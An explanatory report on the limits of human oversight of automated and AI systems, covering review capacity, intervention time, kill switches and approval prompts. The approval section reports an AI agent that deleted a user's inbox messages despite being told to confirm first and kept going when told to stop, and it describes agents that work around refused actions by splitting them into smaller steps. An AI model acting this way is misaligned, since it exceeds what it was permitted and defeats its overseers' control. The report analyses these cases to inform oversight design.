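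These numbers hold only if reviewers notice every wrong decision they check. If they catch only half the errors, they need 6,000 clean checks for the same bound. The insurer has to measure that catch rate separately, for example by planting known errors, because reviewers who approve everything will also report no errors. The system also has to stay the same throughout, so if the supplier updates the model on the third day, the count starts again.

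Random samples often miss rare but serious errors. Suppose that one of the 10,000 decisions a system makes each day refuses to pay for an urgent transplant. A daily sample of 600 has a 6 percent chance of including that decision, so on average nearly 17 days will pass before a reviewer sees such a refusal. Even the 3,000 checks that would establish an error rate below one in 1,000 have a 74 percent chance of missing every such refusal. Random sampling is as likely to select a routine blood test as a transplant. An insurer that cares more about transplants should check every transplant decision and sample the blood tests.

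Sampling also leaves errors in the unsampled decisions uncorrected. The insurer can use a sample to estimate that about 50 people a day are getting wrong answers, but it can't identify all of them that way.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The imaginary insurer's 10.8 seconds is much longer than reviewers spent in one real case. ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A Cigna algorithm flagged tests and procedures that did not match the patient's diagnosis. The doctors then signed the denials in batches, which one former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

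At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, which would occupy about 60 doctors full time for the two months. According to the company's own scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Spending three minutes on each would have taken her more than four times the total number of hours in those months.

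Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payments and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. The algorithm was a simple list of approved pairings that Cigna had adopted more than a decade earlier, so the case is weak evidence of how accurate an AI claims system would be.

Cost helps explain why Cigna's review capacity stayed small. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars, about what many of these claims were worth. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to its system's list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which is less than proper review would have cost. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would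 mean hiring many more medical directors. An insurer in this position has little financial reason to hire them, since the patient pays for the mistakes and Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal.

An auditor can do the same division for an approval process, since the number of approvals and the hours staff spent on them are usually on record. If the result is a second or two per approval, the auditor needs little further evidence that staff weren't reviewing the outputs properly.

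### A thousand targets in a day

The division is less informative when nobody knows how many people did the work. The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for intelligence and targeting. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, labels possible targets and proposes ways to strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

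That is one target every 86 seconds, but analysts did not necessarily spend 86 seconds on each one, because teams worked in parallel and may have prepared some of the targets before the war. With one analyst spending a full hour on each target, 84 analysts on twelve-hour shifts could have covered them all. In the AFP report *AI at war*, Pigman (2026) writes that the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, and that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

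The staffing of an earlier exercise is more suggestive. In 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people, where the original cell had more than 2,000. Much of the difference came from reducing the work of obtaining data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time getting hold of data and 3 percent analysing it. Taken literally, that means 60 people could have done all the analysis of the original 2,000 if they hadn't had to obtain the data themselves. The new cell had a third of that number, so either the software did some of the analysis too or each target got less of it. But Cukor's percentages were an offhand estimate, so they are weak evidence.

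CSIS says human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels the AI produces, and that Maven makes this "quick and straightforward". How long this should take depends on what they are checking. An analyst can confirm in seconds that a picture shows a large building, but finding out who uses the building today takes much longer. Pigman cites media reports that one of the places hit on the first day was a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. Iran said the attack killed 168 children. Pigman does not say whether Maven had flagged the building or how anyone had checked it.

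For some military data, full human review was never possible. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

### Code review when AI writes the code

Software development has the best records of what happens when there is more output than people can review. In most companies, a colleague reads each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it is merged, and the tools log every step.

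By early 2026, Anthropic's engineers were writing 70 to 90 percent of their code with the help of its Claude Code tool, according to the company's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*. A later Anthropic post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports that output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average code change at Meta had doubled in length within a year, while each developer submitted 51 percent more changes. Each developer was therefore producing roughly three times as much code, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

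Companies seem to respond in two different ways, and more of the evidence shows them putting more effort into review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared hundreds of firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, and found that reviews took longer and drew more comments. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November version of their study, which covers 655 firms. Pull requests rose by 35.7 percent and the time to get one approved rose by 56.1 percent. Firms cut the labour they spent on coding by 22.7 percent and increased the labour they spent on review by 43.4 percent. Bug reports did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software developer, had claimed two days earlier that most teams resort to rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. He still suspects that firms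 that pay for engineering analytics, as all of these did, are more disciplined than most.

The other response is to let some work skip human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company after its management told developers to double their output. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. If output did double, people were still reviewing about 50 percent more pull requests than before, which may be why the study also found that human reviews had become less thorough.

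Review rates for AI-written public code are best compared with rates for human-written code in the same projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found no recorded review for 61 percent, and for most of the others the only reviewer was another AI. People took part in reviewing 16 percent. In projects with both AI and human authors, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the AI-written changes and 31 percent of the human-written ones. Many projects evidently reviewed very little to begin with. Some people also review code without leaving a trace on GitHub, and some of the human comments on AI-written changes were only instructions to the agent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which summarises each project separately so that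 the largest don't dominate, found that AI-written changes were less likely to get a review but that the gap was narrowing.

Reviewers themselves report strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who could compare, 56 percent said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Forty-seven percent said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19 percent said this happened less often. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9 percent of those invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner,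 2026) reports a smaller survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review paid for that survey.

Buying an AI review tool doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent once an AI reviewed nearly all of them, but a person still has to approve each one. Most developers in a survey by Newman and colleagues thought AI had made their reviews better and faster. But those who used AI for reviews had as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't, if not slightly more, perhaps because the most overloaded people were the first to try it.

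### Hiring reviewers or slowing the machine

Hiring raises C. The insurer with five reviewers needs 79 more to cover its 10,000 claims, or 88 more to keep the load to 90 percent. The extra salaries may still be less than the system saves, but many organisations never make this comparison, because they budget for the drafting that AI replaces and forget the checking. Tate and Yang write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that the person who drafted a report used to do about 80 percent of the work and the expert who reviewed it 20 percent, and that AI has swapped those shares. Someone with no expertise can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it.

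Experts are also hard to hire quickly. Woodruff reports that in the firms Chen and Stratton studied, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew that part of the code. A new employee adds little of this expert review capacity for months. Tate and Yang worry about where the next reviewers will come from if firms stop hiring the juniors who would have become experts.

Slowing the machine lowers V. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that when anyone can submit AI-generated work, nothing limits submissions to the amount reviewers can check. A cap on the system's output sets that limit. With five reviewers at 80 percent load, the insurer would let its system decide 480 claims a day and handle the rest as it did before. Meta caps the number of changes each of its automated sources can put through in a day at between 10 and 2,000, depending on the source's record.

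*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that if a person has to read every line, the machine can go no faster than its reviewers. This drawback is real but may be smaller than it looks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised the number of code changes they made by 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. If most of the extra output would wait in a queue anyway, little is lost by producing less of it. The developers in Newman and colleagues' study favoured a milder requirement, that authors check and tidy their AI-written code before anyone else sees it. This reduces the number of changes that arrive half finished and shortens each review.

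### Sending the risky cases to people

Risk routing doesn't change V, but uses the available review hours where errors are most likely or most harmful. In the simplest version, which needs no prediction, the insurer could let approvals through without review and send every denial to a person, because a wrong approval costs the company money while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment.

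More elaborate versions use a model to score each output. Adams and colleagues describe a score at Meta that might flag the riskiest 10 percent of code changes and catch 60 percent of those that later cause an incident. Suppose the insurer had an equally good score and its system made 100 wrong decisions a day. Nine reviewers could check the riskiest 1,000 decisions and would see 60 of the wrong ones, compared with about 11 if they checked decisions at random.

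Meta has gone further and lets low-risk changes go in without human review if they pass a set of fixed rules and an AI reviewer. Changes written by bots are first held for a period during which a person can still reject them, so people are on the loop for that time. The system has examined more than 535,000 changes and put through 331,000 of them. Developers later undid these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the usual rate. Those ratios are less impressive than they sound because the system is designed to pick the safest changes, which would probably have done well under any kind of review. Nobody assigned changes at random to human or machine review.

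European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to screening in which an AI system scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked on the image. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other, with practically the same rate of false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

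AI-supported screening also reduced the number of readings by 44 percent in interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* says that about 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction. A hundred mammograms normally need 200 readings, but if 90 of them get one reading and ten get two, they need 110, or 45 percent fewer.

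This trial is the best evidence there is for risk routing, but it supports only limited conclusions. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested removing the second reader, not removing human review altogether. The AI both routed the mammograms and marked the images, and the marks may have contributed more than the routing to the extra cancers found. The radiologists were fairly experienced, and all worked in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

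Any routing scheme depends on the score, and nobody sees the errors in cases scored as safe unless reviewers keep checking a sample of them. Suppose the insurer employs 12 reviewers, who have 72 hours a day between them. Checking the riskiest 1,000 decisions takes 50 hours, and checking a random 150 of the other 9,000 takes another seven and a half, which keeps the load at 80 percent. Over 20 working days, the random checks add up to 3,000. If reviewers are good at spotting errors and find none in that sample, the error rate among decisions not routed to them is probably below one in 1,000. If 40 of the 9,000 are wrong each day, the sample will contain about two of those errors every three days.

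## Working out whether a person can stop the system in time

A system can do serious damage before any of an organisation's overseers can act, even if it has plenty of them and they are competent. This is mainly a risk of on-the-loop oversight.

### The time condition

An overseer can prevent the harm only if:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + stopping time < time to harm

Intervention time runs from the start of the fault, not from the alarm, until the system halts. It has five parts. The first is detection, which lasts until the overseer knows that something is wrong. The overseer then has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. The last part is stopping time, which is how long the system takes to halt once it receives the command.

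Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy a database of customer records. The job takes 10,000 actions, which at five a second last about 33 minutes. Nearly all the actions correct addresses, and about 100 delete duplicate records. Partway through, the agent starts deleting genuine customers' records with every action. An alert appears after 5 seconds. The overseer needs 60 seconds to understand the problem and decide to stop the agent, and another 5 to find and press the stop button. In those 70 seconds the agent takes 350 more actions. If it also has to finish a queue of 100 actions before it halts, the total rises to 450 actions over 90 seconds.

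An instant alert would prevent only 25 of the 350 deletions, while halving the time a person takes to understand the problem would prevent 150. Faster alarms may therefore help little unless they also make the fault easier to understand.

Whether 350 deletions are a disaster depends on the time to harm. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody needs the missing records in the meantime, the overseer has 30 days. If each deletion also sends the customer an email closing the account, the first wrong action does harm immediately, and no overseer could prevent it. A person can then only limit the total. The company has to decide how many wrong actions it could tolerate, and the time to harm becomes the time the agent takes to reach that number, which is ten seconds if the limit is 50.

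### The nuclear industry's 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators don't leave this estimate entirely to the plant's owner. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for a plant's safety systems to start and work without human help if a fault needs a response in less than about 30 minutes. Operators may act during that time, but the safety case, which is the owner's documented argument that the plant is safe, should not rely on them doing so. This affects how engineers size the equipment. A cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last the half hour without anyone opening a valve.

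ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle, and it was not derived by timing operators. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without a full picture of the plant. That picture takes time to form. Bainbridge had noticed that operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no chance to do this.

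An invented example shows how the guide's method works. A fault begins at minute 0, an alarm sounds at minute 1, and the safety system has to be running by minute 45. Analysts estimate that the operators will understand the fault and be ready to act by minute 13, and that the action itself takes 6 minutes. But the starting time used in the safety case has to be minute 31, which is 30 minutes after the alarm. The operators would then finish at minute 37, with 8 minutes to spare. If the safety system had to be running by minute 25, the plant would need an automatic start, even though the operators would probably have finished by minute 19. If the operators needed 40 minutes to get ready, the owner would have to use 40 minutes instead of 30.

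ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the plant alerts the operators. The association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that caused the fault, which leaves the operators less time if the alarm is late.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives example values of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out on the plant. ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure and warns that it may be too short. For an action that the control room directs, ONR wants owners to allow at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus the time for every other step. If passing on the instruction takes 10 minutes, walking to a valve takes 15 and turning it takes 10, the total is 65 minutes.

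ONR allows exceptions. Owners of simpler facilities can argue that the rule adds little, and an older plant can rely on earlier human action if its owner shows why automating the response isn't reasonably practicable. The rule also doesn't cover severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed to withstand, although ONR advises considerable caution about claims that operators will act quickly in such accidents. The most useful exception for people outside the industry is the crane driver, who may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes because she is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop.

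An AI agent can go wrong in many ways, so most people who supervise one are in a different position from the crane driver. A company can bring them closer to that position by telling them to press stop whenever a particular alert appears and investigate afterwards. In the database example, this instruction removes most of the 60 seconds of thinking. Removing all 60 would cut the intervention time to 10 seconds and the number of wrong deletions from 350 to 50. The instruction works only if stopping is safe and the company accepts some unnecessary stops.

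### When the automatic action is wrong

ONR says operators should be able to start a safety system by hand, because they may see the need before the automatic equipment detects it. But they should not be able to cancel "a correct safety system action". For the first 30 minutes, the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening a working safety system while the protection signal for it is still active.

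This is because the two mistakes have very different consequences. Shutting down a healthy reactor usually loses the owner some production, but turning off cooling that the reactor needs may cause an accident. Operators are also most likely to misread the situation when the cooling matters most.

But the automatic action may itself be the danger. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it to make the MAX feel the same to fly as the previous 737, according to Fortune (2020). In each of two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a single failed sensor set off MCAS by mistake, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

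The House Transportation Committee (2020), which investigated the crashes for the US Congress, found that Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with any malfunction even though most of them did not know MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic". That is only one trial, but a test pilot in a simulator should do better than an airline crew who aren't expecting trouble.

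*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, looked at why such assumptions fail. The NTSB was concerned that the crews in the two accidents, who faced several alarms and alerts at once, had not responded as the safety assessments assumed. It left judgment of the pilots' actions to the accident investigations.

ONR explains that a safety system is working correctly if it responds properly to a current demand. MCAS was a handling aid, not a safety system of the nuclear kind, but it might have met that definition taken literally, because it pushed the nose down in response to a sensor signal that required it, even though the signal was false. A design that stops people from cancelling an automatic action therefore has to ensure both that the signal is true and that the response is right.

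One way is to use more than one sensor. Before the MAX could fly again, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required MCAS to use data from two sensors, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). If two sensors disagree, the system can detect that one is faulty but not which one, so it also needs a safe default. With three, it can use the majority reading, provided they don't all fail in the same way.

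The people in charge must also be able to tell whether the demand is real. Where a plant relies on operators to back up a safety system early on, ONR asks for a clear and direct way to confirm that a demand has arisen and that the system has responded properly. If the system malfunctions, nothing should prevent the operators from correcting the problem. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS were badly placed to correct its malfunctions.

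An automatic stop for a software agent is usually easier to justify than MCAS, because a false stop mostly causes delay. The case for letting people cancel an automatic action is stronger when the action is itself dangerous, such as pushing an aircraft's nose down.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

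*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how it happened. A technician installing new trading software missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software switched the old code back on. The old code no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending orders to the market. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

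Knight had a chance to find the fault before it did any damage. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. But nobody had designed those emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts as the market opened, but finding the cause took longer. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these ones were coming from. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's limit or raise automatic alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old code on those servers too.

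The team didn't need to know the cause to disconnect the system. But Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to do so, and without it, disconnecting a large broker from the market during trading hours is a hard decision. They tried to diagnose the problem when they needed to stop the system immediately.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's positions that could have stopped the fault, but the firm had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they built up at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. No one watching a screen could have reacted that quickly, but a program could have. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

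### What EU trading rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) now requires firms that trade by algorithm to have the kind of automatic limits that Knight lacked. Its main controls operate at different stages.

Before an order reaches the market, the firm's software must block it if its price, value or size is outside set limits. The firm must also cap the number of messages it sends. After a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. That last rule reverses the usual on-the-loop arrangement, because the system stops if the person does nothing. If the overseer is slow, the firm loses trading time instead of losing money on bad trades.

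While the system trades, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Companion EU rules for exchanges treat five seconds as the longest delay for an effective alert. At the rate of Knight's fault, a system would make about 7,400 trades in that time, so even a prompt alert is useful mainly for faults that get past the automatic limits.

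In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". This would have withdrawn any orders Knight still had waiting, but it would not have undone trades that had already gone through. Cancelling existing orders also does not stop a faulty algorithm from sending new ones, so the regulation has separate requirements for shutting down an algorithm, which the firm must be able to do without creating disorder in the market.

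Firms must test these controls every year with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind under load.

Rules like these help only if firms follow them and supervisors enforce them. In 2012, the SEC already had a rule requiring brokers to control such risks, and it found that Knight had broken it. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing that February because national supervisors were still applying the European rules differently from one another, including those on controls before trading.

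### How quickly drivers take back control

Automated cars provide the largest set of measurements of how long people take to step in. Some of these cars let the driver look away from the road, then prompt the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in driving simulators. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to respond after a request or a hazard appeared, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 metres.

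Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across groups and conditions. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long they chose to take. Drivers are slower when they have more time, and some use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. More worryingly, holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers took about a second longer the first time they took over than the second. An overseer who has never had to stop a system is in the same position as a driver taking over for the first time.

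These averages also hide the slow drivers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that takeover times are skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than the rest. For example, if nine drivers take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9.2, the average is 2.72. Judged by that average, a car that allowed 3 seconds would seem to leave a small margin, but the tenth driver would be 6.2 seconds late.

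The measured time is also shorter than the time a driver needs to reach safety. Liang and colleagues stop counting when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, but the driver still has to get the car out of danger. In the studies they compared, the recommended time to allow drivers was between 5 and 15 seconds, about 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. Allowing more time isn't always better, because drivers who are warned too early may take the warning for a false alarm.

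Real cars don't always give drivers that long. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two vehicles in situations their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The request to take over came about half a second before the vehicle left the lane. That is less than the shortest average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, so a driver who waited for the request would almost certainly have been too late.

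Drivers know roughly what they will have to do and have the controls in front of them, but someone supervising a software agent may first have to find out what it was working on. The 60 seconds in the database example could easily be too short, so a company should plan for its slower overseers and add a margin.

### What to do when people are too slow

If the intervention time is longer than the time to harm, telling overseers to be more alert will rarely make them fast enough. Bainbridge suggested shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and relying on manual shutdown only if the process can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When faults develop somewhat faster, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking, but this takes frequent training on a realistic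 simulator. She thought failures that unfold within a few seconds required a reliable automatic response.

Designers can change either side of the time condition in several ways. The table applies some of them to the database agent, assuming the overseer still takes 70 seconds to stop it.

| Arrangement | Genuine customers deleted | Time for the normal job |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 350 | 33 minutes |
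| Automatic stop at 20 deletions in a minute | 20 | 33 minutes, plus any false stops |
| At most one action of any kind every 10 seconds | 7 | 28 hours |
| At most one deletion every 10 seconds, other actions at full speed | 7 | About 33 minutes |
| Two-minute holding period for every action | 0 | 35 minutes |

**Automatic stops.** The stop in the table works because the normal job includes only about three deletions a minute, so 20 is clearly abnormal. The faulty agent reaches that number in four seconds, before the alert has even appeared. But automatic stops can also trigger by mistake. An agent that runs for eight hours at five actions a second takes 144,000 actions, and if one in 10,000 wrongly triggers a stop, the agent will halt 14 times a day. If each restart takes ten minutes, the company loses well over two hours. Raising the threshold reduces the interruptions but allows more damage.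 An automatic stop also catches only the faults its designers thought to describe, so this one would miss an agent that wrongly deleted ten customers a minute.

A company can set a rate limit by dividing the number of wrong actions it can tolerate by the intervention time. If it can tolerate seven in 70 seconds, the agent may take one action every ten seconds. A half-hour job would last more than a day if this limit covered every action, and most companies would soon remove it. Limiting only deletions adds almost no delay, because the job needs only about 100 of them. But the company has to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and a faulty agent can also do harm without deleting anything, for instance by overwriting every address with the same one.

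With a two-minute holding period, the agent prepares its actions at full speed, but each one waits two minutes before taking effect. When the overseer presses stop after 70 seconds, all 350 wrong deletions are still waiting, and the system can discard them. Meta's hold on code changes written by bots works on the same principle.

A hold helps only if someone can spot the fault in the waiting actions. If the alert depends on customers complaining that their accounts have disappeared, it can't appear until the first deletions take effect. The 70 seconds start then, and the agent still deletes 350 customers' accounts. The hold also has to be longer than the intervention time of whoever is on duty. A two-minute hold doesn't help overnight if the only overseer is asleep, though the company could hold deletions until morning.

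Holding actions delays the work, but only slightly if the actions don't depend on one another. If the agent had to see the result of each action before choosing the next, 10,000 two-minute holds would take almost 14 days. For urgent work, such as blocking a stolen bank card, even one two-minute delay may do more harm than the occasional mistake.

**Reversible actions.** A designer can also extend the time to harm instead of speeding up the overseer. If "delete" only hides a customer's record and the system keeps a copy for 30 days, the overseer can restore all 350 customers the next morning. The company has to pay for the storage, and build and test the restore process in advance. Keeping personal data for longer may also conflict with privacy rules. Restoring a record doesn't undo what happened while it was hidden, such as a delivery that wasn't sent because the customer was missing from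 the system. The time to harm is then the time until the first such consequence.

**A safe state.** Every kind of stop requires a state in which the system can be left without causing harm. A crane can usually stop where it is. Bainbridge gave the example of an aircraft in the air, which can't simply be switched off and has to be kept stable. Software falls somewhere in between. An agent that halts halfway through moving records from one database to another may leave some customers' records in both and others in neither. If Knight had disconnected after twenty minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares. Designing a safe state means deciding what happens to unfinished work, for example by having the agent complete or undo each small batch before it halts. That takes engineering effort and lengthens the stopping time.

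**Not deploying.** None of these options is good enough when the harm comes too fast for people to stop, engineers can't make the automatic response reliable, and the system has no safe state. Bainbridge advised against building such a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An organisation that doesn't deploy the system gives up its benefits, which can include safety if the people doing the work now make more mistakes than the machine would. It may keep some of those benefits by putting a person in the loop instead, if it has enough reviewers and the work can tolerate the delay.

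## Having a person approve each action

To make an AI agent wait for a person's approval, an organisation needs separate software between the agent and its tools that lets nothing through until a person answers. Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough, because an instruction is only text that the agent may fail to follow. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

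### The approval procedure

The organisation first has to choose which actions need a person's approval. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It can read and search files without asking because doing so changes nothing. This rule protects better against damage than against leaks, since a file may contain a password. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

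The approver then sees a prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?", while the most informative show either a plan in words or the exact changes to a file. It can be hard to tell from a raw command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

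The person can usually approve once, approve and not be asked again, or refuse. The second option has the largest consequences, because it takes the person out of the loop for every later action it covers. An approval should apply only to the exact action the person saw. If an agent changes the recipient of an email after the person has approved it, the software should ask again, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

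After a refusal, the agent will often look for another way to reach the same goal. If a user refuses to let it delete a folder, it can still ask to empty the folder one file at a time, and after the tenth request the user may give in. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Claude Code's automated reviewer, an AI model that can replace the human approver, sends each refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and brings in a person. Human approvers could use a similar limit, after which a colleague or manager would take over.

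### Automation bias, anchoring and approval fatigue

An approver can fail in three ways that look the same in the records. Suppose the analyst at the imaginary bank approves a fraudulent payment that the software marked as legitimate.

She may have shown automation bias by accepting the software's mark instead of looking for evidence herself, and so never rung the customer. Or she may have looked at the evidence but started from the software's answer and adjusted too little, so that a payment she would otherwise have found alarming seemed only slightly odd. This is anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one receives. Or she may have approved 200 harmless payments since the morning and stopped reading them. This is approval fatigue, which can happen even if the software makes no recommendation.

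Fatigue and anchoring have different remedies. A break may help with fatigue, but it doesn't stop the software's answer from anchoring the analyst's judgment. Hiding that answer until she has made up her mind removes the anchor at first, but gives her more work on every payment, which could tire her sooner.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 members of the public to judge defendants from witness statements, with advice from a supposed AI system. In one case the advice contradicted the statements. Of the 76 people who saw that advice before judging, only 26 gave the right answer. Another 15 accepted the advice, and 35 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, partway between the evidence and the advice. An auditor who counted only how often people agreed with the AI might have concluded that there was little automation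 bias, and would have missed most of the damage.

Advice can also shift the judgements of trained staff. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten licensed therapists who audit the notes of a US mental health network. After the audit screen began to show an AI's pass or fail recommendations, the average pass rate rose by only about 2 percent, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35 percent fall to a 35 percent rise. Reviews took 8 percent less time. Nobody had independently established the right answers, so the study can't show whether the auditors' accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same.

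Some of the evidence on fatigue is self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. The true figures are probably worse, since few people like to admit approving requests they haven't read.

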